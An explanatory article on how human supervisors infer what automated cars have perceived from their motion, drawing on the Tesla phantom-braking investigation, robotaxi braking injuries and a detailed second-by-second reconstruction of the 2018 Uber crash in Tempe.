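# Inferring What an Automated System Perceives from How It Behaves

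## What is a supervisor trying to find out?

Many automated systems have a human supervisor whose job is to step in when they go wrong. The supervisor can watch what the system does but usually cannot see what it has detected, so they have to infer this from its behaviour. If a car slows down near a cyclist, for example, the supervisor may conclude that it has noticed the cyclist. Most of the evidence on how well this inference works comes from automated driving, where the behaviour is public and a wrong guess can kill someone.

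A car is steering itself along a city street at 55 km/h while the driver supervises. Ahead, a pedestrian walks towards the kerb, looking at her phone. The car slows to 50. The driver has a second or two to decide whether the car has detected the pedestrian. If it has, the driver probably doesn't need to brake. If it slowed for some other reason, it may be about to drive on as if she weren't there.

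A car "registers" or "perceives" a pedestrian when something inside the system represents her in a form that later computations and decisions can use. Neither word implies that the car experiences anything. "Internal perception" means what the system has registered, in this sense, about its surroundings.

### From the sensor to the brake

A chain of computations runs from the light bouncing off the pedestrian to the pressure in the brake lines, and it can break at any link. (Some newer systems train one network to do most of this work. The links are then functions and not separate programs, but the ways of failing are much the same.)

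Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, first collect raw signals from the street. If low sun blinds the camera or a parked van hides the pedestrian, the car carries on as if nobody were there. Detection software then groups the signals into objects with positions. If it misses the pedestrian, the car also carries on, so a missed detection looks the same from the driver's seat as a blinded sensor. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats the output of perception as an imperfect picture of the actual world, and concentrates on two kinds of error, misdetection and measurement noise. With noise, the car detects the pedestrian but slightly misjudges where she is, so the driver may feel it brake late, too gently, or in small jerks as the estimate of her position wanders.

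Classification assigns the object a type. If the software labels a pedestrian a signpost, the car may pass her at full speed even though it has located her accurately. If it labels her a cyclist, the car may brake anyway, and the driver will never know about the mistake. The label can also carry a degree of uncertainty. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two designs that differ in how much perceptual uncertainty they pass on to planning. The design that passed on more coped better with complex simulated traffic in which the car's moves changed what happened next. A car built this way could well slow for an object it classifies as only probably a person.

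Tracking links detections over time so that the system can estimate a pedestrian's speed and direction. When the track breaks, the system treats her as a new object with no history, and the car may slow, speed up and slow again, or fail to respond at all. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 involved a fault of this kind. Path prediction then estimates where she will go. If it predicts that she will wait at the kerb, the car holds its speed even though it has located, labelled and tracked her, and the driver cannot tell this from a failure to detect her.

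The planner chooses the car's next movement from what the car has perceived, the route and the rules. It can fail even when every earlier stage has worked correctly. It may choose a path that is too fast or too close, which a driver could mistake for a missed detection or simply for inconsiderate driving. If the brakes, the last stage, respond weakly to a correct command, the driver feels the same late, soft deceleration that a noisy position estimate would produce.

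So the seven kinds of failure give the driver perhaps three or four different things to see. Engineers can tell the failures apart because they have records from inside the system. To test the planner, *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software in simulation, checks whether the planned path collides with the objects that the earlier modules detected, rather than the objects that were really there. If the path avoids every detected object but hits a pedestrian those modules missed, the method does not count this as a planner failure. To test the control module, it compares the car's actual movement with the planned one. The driver can see the actual movement, but not which objects the system detected or what path it planned.

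### Four things "it saw her" can mean

A driver who says "it saw her" might mean only that there was a sensor return, such as some pixels or a cluster of laser points, from the place where she stood. The driver might instead mean that the system had detected an object there, with a position and a size. A stricter listener would require the system to have correctly classified the object as a pedestrian. An engineer might use the phrase only if the system had a representation of her that changed the car's planned path from what it would have been on an empty street.

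These do not always build on one another. An object in the lane can affect the plan even if the system never classifies it correctly, and a correctly classified pedestrian can leave the plan unchanged if the system predicts that she will stay where she is. A sensor return alone is not internal perception, because later stages cannot use the pedestrian as an object until the software has represented her as one.

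Philion and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to measure the last of these meanings in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the objects a detector reported. Each run gives a probability distribution over the car's positions at successive moments, up to four seconds ahead according to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024). The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much one differs from the other. A perfect detector scores zero. Missing a pedestrian at the kerb ahead would normally raise the score a good deal, while missing one far behind the car would barely change it. When Philion and colleagues asked online workers to judge the quality of different detections in the same scene, the workers agreed with this score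 significantly more often than with existing ones, so it seems to reflect what untrained people care about.

The measurement also comes close to what the driver at the kerb cares about, but the driver wants to know whether the car would stop if she stepped out. A car can be fully ready to stop and have no reason to slow yet. The measurement also requires the true objects and a second run of the planner, while a driver sees only one run, in real time, and isn't given the answer.

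### Who is watching, and with what

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary for the driver's job. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the human's role at both levels as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be available to take over on request. Level 4 needs no driver within a limited service area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere.

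The kerb scene involves a Level 2 system. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explained that a Level 2 system does only part of the work of detecting and responding to objects and events. The driver must do the rest and be ready to take over "with or without notice". A Level 3 system must manage time-critical situations itself before it hands over. The levels describe the roles that the design assigns, regardless of what people do, so a driver who has stopped watching still counts as the driver.

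For this job, the Level 2 driver has the view through the windscreen, the feel of the car's motion and whatever the dashboard shows. Carsten and Martens (2018) point out in *How can humans understand their automated cars?* that even with a display that draws the surrounding traffic, the driver still has to infer what the car has *not* detected.

A test operator sits in the same seat but is there to watch a system that its makers are not yet ready to leave unsupervised. The company may add a screen that shows detections, and engineers can replay the logs afterwards, but at the kerb the operator has the same second or two to decide.

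Remote assistants have the best view of the three but the least chance to use it. Waymo (2024), whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, says its remote staff can call up live feeds from the exterior cameras, a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and a rewind function. But they do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty for 3,000 cars, answering requests that the cars send. The trucking company Aurora has a similar system. Its remote specialists can advise a truck but cannot drive it, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to the US senator Edward Markey. Signals take a median of 150 to 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an agent, and Waymo's reply to Markey says the whole exchange, including reading and answering the request, takes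 seconds. Waymo adds that it did not design these requests for avoiding collisions in real time. It is not known how often remote staff get involved, because all seven companies questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* declined to disclose it.

Even a full stop can be weak evidence of what an automated car has recognised, as an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, reports that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car had sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", though a bystander would have assumed from the stop that it had recognised the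 bus and its signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The question does not prove that the software had failed to recognise the signals, since Waymo's cars also send queries when they could confidently proceed.

### Why the driver cannot wait for proof

Some rough arithmetic shows how tight the kerb scene is. Say the pedestrian's crossing point is 40 metres ahead when the car reaches 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the car then holds that speed. The time the driver can spend watching before it is too late to stop short of her is

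t = d/v − v/(2a) − r

where d is the distance, v the speed, a the deceleration under hard braking and r the time the driver takes to react and get the brakes working. With a at 7 metres per second squared, a fair figure for a dry road, and r at one second, t comes to about 0.9 seconds. The only proof available from the driver's seat is the car going on to brake properly for her. A driver who waits two seconds for that proof and then reacts will reach her before the brakes bite.

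One second is also optimistic for someone who has been supervising rather than driving. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that supervising drivers lose track of the road and of what the automation is doing, and may not have enough time to recover after a sudden failure. If r is two seconds, t is already below zero. Carsten and Martens therefore want the driver to keep their eyes on the road, at least one hand on the wheel and a foot ready at the brake. They concede that drivers will not much like this, since the system is meant to relax them.

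Beckers and colleagues gave 250 people written accounts of a crash in which a partly automated car suddenly handed control to the driver. Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale than an attentive driver's, and they understood that lower awareness made the crash harder to avoid. They still held the driver mainly responsible and shifted no blame to the car or its maker.

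A driver who brakes early every time can surprise the traffic behind, defeats the purpose of the automation, and never learns whether the car would have stopped by itself.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

With so little time to check, a driver falls back on an existing opinion of the car. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation, gives the usual definitions of trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, namely what the supervisor leaves to the system. Beliefs about the system influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and the supervisor acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Reliance can be inconsistent with trust. Carsten and Martens describe a simulator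 study in which many people took over from a system that they had said could cope, while others did not intervene in situations that they had said it could not handle.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. A supervisor's trust has to match reliability in the situation at hand, not just on average, so Lee and See also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it follows differences between one function or moment and another. Suppose a car's reliability, the proportion of pedestrians it yields to correctly, is 99 in 100 by day and 80 in 100 at night. A driver who does most trips by day and expects about 97 in 100 at all hours may be right overall and still badly overtrust the car after dark.

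Lee and See divide the grounds for trust in automation into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and note that people infer one from another. A driver who takes a 5 km/h drop in speed as a sign that the car has detected a pedestrian is inferring process from performance. How reliable that inference is depends on what else makes the car slow down.

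## Why might an automated car slow down?

The car slowed from 55 km/h to 50 as the pedestrian walked towards the road. She may well have been the reason, but a speed limit, a van ahead, a shadow on the tarmac or the driver pressing a button on the steering wheel could have caused the same drop.

### Many reasons, one speed

At any moment a planner may have several reasons to hold the speed down, and the car can drive at only one speed. A simple planner could work out a maximum speed for each reason and take the lowest:

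v = min(v_set, v_limit, v_turn, v_lead, v_hazard)

Here v_set is the speed the driver has chosen, v_limit is the legal limit, v_turn is the speed at which the car can take the next bend or junction, v_lead is the speed that keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, and v_hazard is the speed that leaves room for anything else that might get in the way. Real planners are more complicated, and a single trained network may not compute these terms separately. In either case, the driver sees only the resulting speed, v, and has to infer the reason for it.

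Suppose the car has detected the pedestrian and would limit its speed to 52 km/h because of her, but the speed limit drops to 50 just before she reaches the kerb. The car slows to 50. A driver who concludes from this that the car detected her is right, but the car would have slowed to 50 even if it had missed her.

The table applies nine common causes to the kerb scene.

| Cause of the slowing | What the system has perceived | What would tell it apart from outside |
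|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | Her position, and a path that may cross the car's | The car brakes harder if she keeps coming and speeds up if she turns away |
| Another object, such as a cyclist or an opening car door | That object, and perhaps not the pedestrian | The slowing starts and ends with the other object's movements |
| A planned turn or stop | Possibly nothing beyond the car's own position on the route | The indicator comes on, and the car slows at the same junction when the street is empty |
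| A speed limit or map entry | A road sign, or nothing if the limit comes from a stored map | The car settles at the limit, at the same place on every trip |
| A vehicle ahead | That vehicle's distance and speed | Brake lights or a shrinking gap, then a speed that follows the other vehicle's |
| A false detection | An object that does not exist, or a real one at the wrong distance or speed | Nobody can find a cause, even afterwards |
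| Low confidence | Something it cannot identify, or only that its sensor signal is poor | The car stays slow through glare, fog or heavy rain, whatever individual road users do |
| A driver setting | Nothing new | The driver has just changed the set speed, the following distance or the driving mode |
| A handover to the driver | Perhaps a hazard, perhaps only an internal fault | A chime or message, after which the automation symbol goes out |

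The system must have perceived the pedestrian only if she caused the car to slow down. The car could also slow down because of a planned turn, a stored speed limit or a changed setting, none of which requires the system to perceive anything in the road.

Most of the clues in the right-hand column also take too long to gather. With about 0.9 seconds to spare, the driver can glance for an indicator, a brake light ahead or a message on the dashboard. The driver would have to come back another day to find out whether the car slows at this spot on an empty street. Even then, the driver could draw the wrong conclusion, because a camera system that misclassifies a bridge's shadow as an obstacle may brake there every sunny afternoon, much as it would in response to a map entry.

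False detections include wrong distances and speeds as well as imaginary obstacles. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, counts all of these among the errors that can cause unwanted braking. For example, if the system detects a van ahead but places it ten metres nearer than it is, the car may brake sharply. The driver would probably think the car was keeping an overcautious following distance.

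Low confidence is harder still to recognise, because the car may be responding to the state of its own sensors. When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed software to detect when the system's vision was degraded, according to NHTSA. A car designed to slow in response to such a signal would brake without detecting an object. A trained network might also slow for something that merely tends to appear near hazards, such as a row of parked cars outside a school.

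### Detecting something and not slowing

An automated car may hold its speed even though it has detected a pedestrian, because it predicts that she will wait at the kerb. If that prediction is wrong, the driver can't tell until the pedestrian steps out.

The car may also steer around her. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) describes the choice a robotaxi's software makes between braking and steering clear. If the car steers, the evidence that it has detected her is a small sideways shift in the lane, which a driver who watches only the speed will miss.

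In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) review an emergency braking system that brakes only when no steering, braking or accelerating manoeuvre could still avoid the collision. Such a system could track a pedestrian for several seconds without braking, because the car could still swerve.

Pan and colleagues' own design is a backup channel that has a separate lidar and can brake the car independently. It computes the corridor that the car's body will sweep along the planned path and discards lidar returns from outside it. A pedestrian standing just outside the corridor therefore produces a lidar return, but the channel doesn't register her as an object, even if the main system is tracking her. The shape of the corridor matters most on tight turns. If it is too narrow, an obstacle enters it only when the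 car is too close to stop in time. If it is too wide, the channel mistakes kerbs and parked cars for obstacles in the car's path.

An object inside the corridor does not always trigger the brakes immediately. The backup channel waits for evidence to persist over several lidar scans, so that one noisy measurement cannot stop the car. It skips this wait if the object is already close and blocks enough of the path. Uber's test car in Tempe had a one-second delay before hard braking, also meant to limit false alarms. During these delays, the driver feels no braking even though the system has detected something.

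A car's failure to brake before a crash does not establish the cause. NHTSA identified 211 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in which the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. It said that a situation could exceed the system's abilities, such as obstacle detection "and/or forward path planning". Some of those cars may therefore have detected what they hit.

A car can also keep braking while its detector misses the object ahead. *The missing link* (2021) presents a method for arguing that a perception component is safe enough. In its case study, a car brakes for another car that the detector intermittently loses. Fewer than 14 missed detections could not interrupt the braking dangerously. Two separate runs of nine misses were also harmless, because the tracker filled the gaps. The driver can therefore feel smooth braking even when the detector has missed the car ahead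 nine times in a row.

### Where to set the threshold

Perception software seldom delivers certainty, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to brake. Say the system estimates a probability p that the car will hit something unless it brakes. Braking for nothing has a cost C_f, and failing to brake for a real hazard has a cost C_m. The expected cost of braking is (1 − p)C_f and that of driving on is pC_m, so the car should brake when

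p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake once the probability of a hazard reaches 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%.

The harm a false alarm does depends heavily on how hard the car brakes. *Vision Zero* (2019), a proposal for preventing road accidents by braking earlier and more gently, explains that makers tune emergency braking for an extremely low rate of false alarms, because a sudden stop is frightening and may cause a rear-end collision. This tuning makes the system miss more hazards. The proposal instead limits jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to avoid startling the driver or the traffic behind. False alarms then do less harm, so designers can set the system to respond to weaker evidence.

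The same car may need much less evidence of a hazard to slow slightly than to make an emergency stop. A designer could reasonably program a small reduction in speed, such as the 5 km/h drop at the kerb, to happen on weak evidence.

The threshold changes what the driver should conclude. Suppose a car passes 1,000 people near the kerb, of whom 100 are about to step out. With a low threshold, it slows for 95 of those 100 and for 180 of the other 900. After its maker raises the threshold, it slows for 60 of the 100 and 9 of the 900.

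| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows | 275 times | 69 times |
| Share of those people who are about to step out | 35% | 87% |
| The car holds its speed | 725 times | 931 times |
| Share of those people who are about to step out | 0.7% | 4.3% |

After the change, slowing is much better evidence of a real hazard, but holding speed is much worse evidence of safety, because the people the car passes without slowing are about six times as likely to step out as before. Yet the car's perception may not have changed. It could have detected all 40 people it failed to slow for, with an estimate for each that fell just below the new threshold.

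In the backup channel that Pan and colleagues designed, the number of lidar scans over which the evidence must persist also acts as a threshold. Requiring fewer scans would presumably let the channel brake sooner for real hazards, but also make it brake more often when there is no hazard. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so engineers have to improve the perception or the prediction to reduce both.

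Drivers do not normally know where the threshold is, and a software update can move it overnight.

### Phantom braking and PE22002

The best-documented case of unexplained slowing involves the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of these cars, PE22002, on 16 February 2022. The opening summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, *ODI Resume* (2022), cites 354 complaints in nine months that the cars braked unexpectedly at highway speed, often repeatedly in one drive. NHTSA had 758 complaints by early May, according to its information request to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022). It closed the case on 29 June 2026, and its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182.

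NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing summary, covers 695,000 cars. Tesla's own records contained another 25,731 reports, some of them duplicates of those sent to the regulator. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is ordinary braking, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, while losing 20 mph in one second requires about 9, close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road.

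Drivers said they had seen no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many said they were on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows across the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. NHTSA found no collisions. These events happened with cruise control or a more advanced assistance feature engaged, and NHTSA distinguished them from automatic emergency braking, which sounds and displays a collision warning. A driver who hears no warning therefore has at least one clue about which system braked.

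In *NHTSA Complaint #11450355*, VehicleFlaws' copy of a report in NHTSA's files, a Model 3 driver describes two false braking events on the same Arizona highway on one day in February 2022. One happened while the car was passing a large truck and the other "for no notable reason". The complaint gives little evidence of the cause beyond these details. The system may have placed the truck in the wrong lane, or it may have reacted both times to something else that the driver never noticed.

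In its 2022 letter, NHTSA required Tesla to state whether the system had detected a target in each incident, which would separate these possibilities. It also told Tesla to explain each condition that could cause unnecessary braking separately, and asked for tests involving metal bridges, S-shaped curves, oncoming traffic, large trucks, shadow patterns, glare and dirty cameras. In a second request, NHTSA (2024) repeated the question about targets and asked for speeds and decelerations for 148 clips already classed as false-positive slowdowns.

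The public has not seen the answers. Tesla (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its final response confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that they would show competitors how its software works. The closing summary does not give the share of incidents in which the system had detected a target. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how often the cars braked for a nonexistent obstacle, how often for a real vehicle in another lane, and how often for no object at all.

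NHTSA says only this about the cause: Tesla's complaint and field data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Drivers interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) blamed the same change. This is plausible because a shadow returns no radar echo, and a system with radar could use that to rule out an obstacle. But NHTSA names no mechanism, and the timing is weak evidence when software changes so often.

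The decline in reports is difficult to interpret too. Tesla released firmware updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected deceleration, and NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure. The updates may well have helped, but the complaints on file more than doubled between mid-February and early May 2022, when the updates were already going out. NHTSA observes that complaints rose and fell with publicity, including a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation. Some owners will have reported old incidents late, and others will have stopped reporting new ones.

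The record also doesn't show what the updates changed. If Tesla improved the detection of shadows, the cars became better both at braking when they should and at not braking when they shouldn't. If it raised the threshold for braking, they may now respond later to real hazards. A drop in complaints about unnecessary braking would look the same in either case. The 2022 letter included missed emergency braking in its definition of the alleged defect, but the 2024 letter left it out, and the closing summary covers only unwanted deceleration.

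NHTSA closed the case because complaints had dropped and it saw "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It stated that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists. NHTSA was judging the consequences of the braking, and its decision does not establish what the cars had perceived when they braked.

### Hard braking in robotaxi tests

Test operators at robotaxi companies have reported braking violent enough to injure them. TechCrunch obtained workplace-injury records from the US safety regulator OSHA, and SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* puts the total at no fewer than 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

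Automated cars have stopped suddenly for quite different reasons. One Waymo car braked for children in its path, so hard that its operator took 175 days off work. Mogg reports that Zoox drivers described stops for road debris that did not exist. In Phoenix, a Waymo operator missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained stop, and in at least two other incidents Waymo's cars braked hard for no clear reason. Mogg reasonably raises the possibility of a false detection there, but nothing published confirms it.

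Some Zoox cars also stopped in what the company calls a "nogo" event, when an internal problem shuts down the whole automated system. SlashGear gives no figures for these events, but one employee said they caused extremely abrupt braking, even at high speed. An internal fault can therefore make a car brake hard on an empty road, so an operator can't conclude from hard braking alone that the car has detected something.

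Injury records cannot show how common each cause is, because they leave out every stop that hurt nobody. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* points out that the number of injuries also rose as the companies drove more test miles. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the millions of miles driven. It recalled its robotaxis in 2025 after an NHTSA investigation of abrupt braking, and says it fixed the software defect behind that recall. The braking its test drivers still complained of in 2026 could come from a different fault, or from a braking threshold Zoox deliberately set low.

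## What did the fatal crash in Tempe show about reading perception from motion?

For most of the unexplained braking described so far, outsiders do not know what the car had perceived. They do know for the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, because the NTSB obtained the system's records and published them almost second by second. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV that Uber had modified to drive itself hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her.

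Early commentators had little more than the outcome and a video. The car had not braked hard for the pedestrian, which suggested that it had not detected her. A week after the crash, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the president of Velodyne, which made the car's lidar, was "baffled" by the car's failure to recognise the pedestrian. The president was confident that the lidar could image a woman with a bicycle, and noted that it does not decide when to brake. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* listed three ways the lidar might have failed, but warned that any conclusion was speculative. NTSB's *Preliminary Report* later disclosed that radar and lidar had both registered the pedestrian about six seconds before impact.

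### What the system recorded

The table combines the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* with the more precise speeds in the agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | Held its speed |
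| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary | Held its speed |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Held its speed |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Held its speed |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | Planned, at 3.6 seconds, to slow for a right turn |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Held its speed |
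| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Held its speed |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Was slowing for the turn; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Identified an emergency; began suppressing braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Ended suppression; sounded an alert; planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel |

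The system detected Herzberg in good time but then mispredicted her path for about four seconds. Uber's software based its predictions partly on an object's class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The software also used an object's tracking history, the positions where it had previously detected the object. But it discarded that history whenever the object's classification changed. Just after a change, it usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. If a new classification as a vehicle or bicycle lasted, the software had some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car, rather than cross the road.

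The pedestrian's earlier positions, which the software discarded, would have been enough to predict the collision. She was about 10 feet from the central reservation 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she was roughly 10 feet further on and had just entered the left through lane. That is about 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walk. Extending her path at that speed puts her in the car's lane from about 1.6 seconds before impact, very close to when the software first detected her there.

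The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only from the observed velocity of something it kept classifying as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. "It saw her" can mean four things: the sensors picked her up, the software detected an object, it classified her correctly, or her presence changed the car's plan. The first two were true from 5.6 seconds before impact, and the third never happened. The fourth first happened at 1.5 seconds, when the software planned to steer to her right, but that became impossible 0.3 seconds later.

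### The car slowed, but not for her

Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the car began to slow down. To a bystander, this would have looked like a late, feeble response to Herzberg. NTSB attributes the initial slowing to the car's planned right turn at Curry Road, about 400 feet (120 metres) beyond the crash site. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the system had generated the plan to slow down while still predicting that Herzberg would stay out of the car's lane. The final report states that the system did not reduce the car's speed in response to her.

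The slowing was gentle. Between 1.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact, the speed fell from 43.8 to 40.5 mph:

a = (43.8 − 40.5) × 0.447 / 1.3 ≈ 1.1 metres per second squared

The rounded speeds in the *Vehicle Automation Report*, 44 and 40 mph, give a deceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared instead. Both figures are below the mildest of the typical Tesla slowdowns and at most a fifth of the 7 metres per second squared that Uber allowed its system to use.

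The car did not brake for about four seconds after the system detected the pedestrian. It then slowed down, but it would have done so even if the road had been empty.

Even writers who had documents to consult misreported the car's deceleration, and they erred in opposite directions. *Blind Spot*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, presents the gradual slowing as the car's response to the pedestrian, in place of hard braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the car "did not even slow down". The preliminary report may have caused some of the confusion, since it gave the car's speed as 43 mph at first detection and 39 mph at impact without explaining the difference.

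A blogger came closer, guessing in *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* that the car had been planning to move into the right-turn lane. Soon after the crash, the blogger had also listed four likely causes, expecting only one to be true. Two were true. The system had misclassified Herzberg as a bicycle, and it had planned to stop but could not apply the brakes. The blogger had not suspected that Uber had deliberately blocked hard braking.

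### Action suppression

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It held back any planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path.

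Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, in which a system still in development could detect a hazard that was not there and cause an extreme manoeuvre. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable on technical grounds, but it objected to combining the delay with another rule about what the car did when the delay ended. If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, and would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

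In Tempe, the delay ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. At the start, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If the brakes had acted instantly, stopping short of her would have required a deceleration of roughly 8.4 metres per second squared, which was over Uber's limit but just within the 9.0 that police measured for this car on this road. A second later, the car was about 3.5 metres away and would have needed about 46 metres per second squared, around five times what its tyres could deliver. The delay made it almost certain that the system would determine the crash was unavoidable and, under the second rule, not brake hard.

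The delay also hid the system's one correct judgement about the pedestrian. The car was already slowing at about 0.9 metres per second squared just before the system identified the emergency, and at about 1.2 during the delay. A person in the car could hardly have felt the difference. According to the final report, the operator got no alert when the delay began, although IEEE Spectrum's account of the investigation says she did.

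It is unclear whether the car slowed for Herzberg. The system sounded its alert and generated a plan for a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, but because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the car had started to carry out the plan before the operator grabbed the wheel. The recorded speed does drop faster in those 0.2 seconds, from 40.5 to 39.0 mph. A small timing error makes a large difference over so short an interval, so I would not conclude much from the drop.

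### What an attentive operator could have learned

The operator was not watching the road, so the car's motion did not mislead her. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The crash therefore cannot show how people interpret a car's slowing, only how useful the slowing would have been to someone who was watching.

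That person would have had little other evidence of what the system perceived. The tablet in the car showed the route and the car's own movement, but no detections. Until the autumn of 2017, a colleague in the passenger seat would have monitored the car's path on a laptop and noted unexpected behaviour. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes how Uber phased out this second role and left one operator to do both jobs.

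The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and an attentive operator would then have seen a woman walking across the next lane towards the car's lane. The car's steady speed of 44 to 45 mph was a good reason to worry, but it didn't prove that the system had missed her. Uber's instructions made it harder to decide whether to intervene. The company expected operators to step in when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had made an error or misclassified something.

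The NTSB puts the last moment for full braking at about 2 seconds before impact, which looks cautious. That is roughly the 2.1 seconds the car would have taken to stop, but a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed. By the formula used for the kerb scene, full braking from 1.1 seconds before impact would have been just enough to stop the car in time. An operator who needed one second to react would still have had to decide to brake by about 2.1 seconds before impact.

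The car had barely begun to slow by then, if it had begun at all. By 1.5 seconds it had lost only 0.8 mph. So an operator who waited to see whether the car would respond to Herzberg would have felt, at best, a faint deceleration at about the last moment they could still act, and the car would have been slowing for the turn. An operator who thought it was slowing for her might have waited another second to brake, which was too long.

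The operator had completed the loop, which included the turn at Curry Road, 73 times with the system driving, and so had reason to expect the car to slow there whether or not a person was in the road. That experience might have made the operator less likely to mistake slowing for a sign that the car had detected someone.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In *Death By Uber 3*, Marc Green doubts that attention would have saved Herzberg, arguing that people who supervise a reliable system react more slowly than people who drive. He cites a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers took about 0.9 seconds to respond to a vehicle entering their lane, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds.

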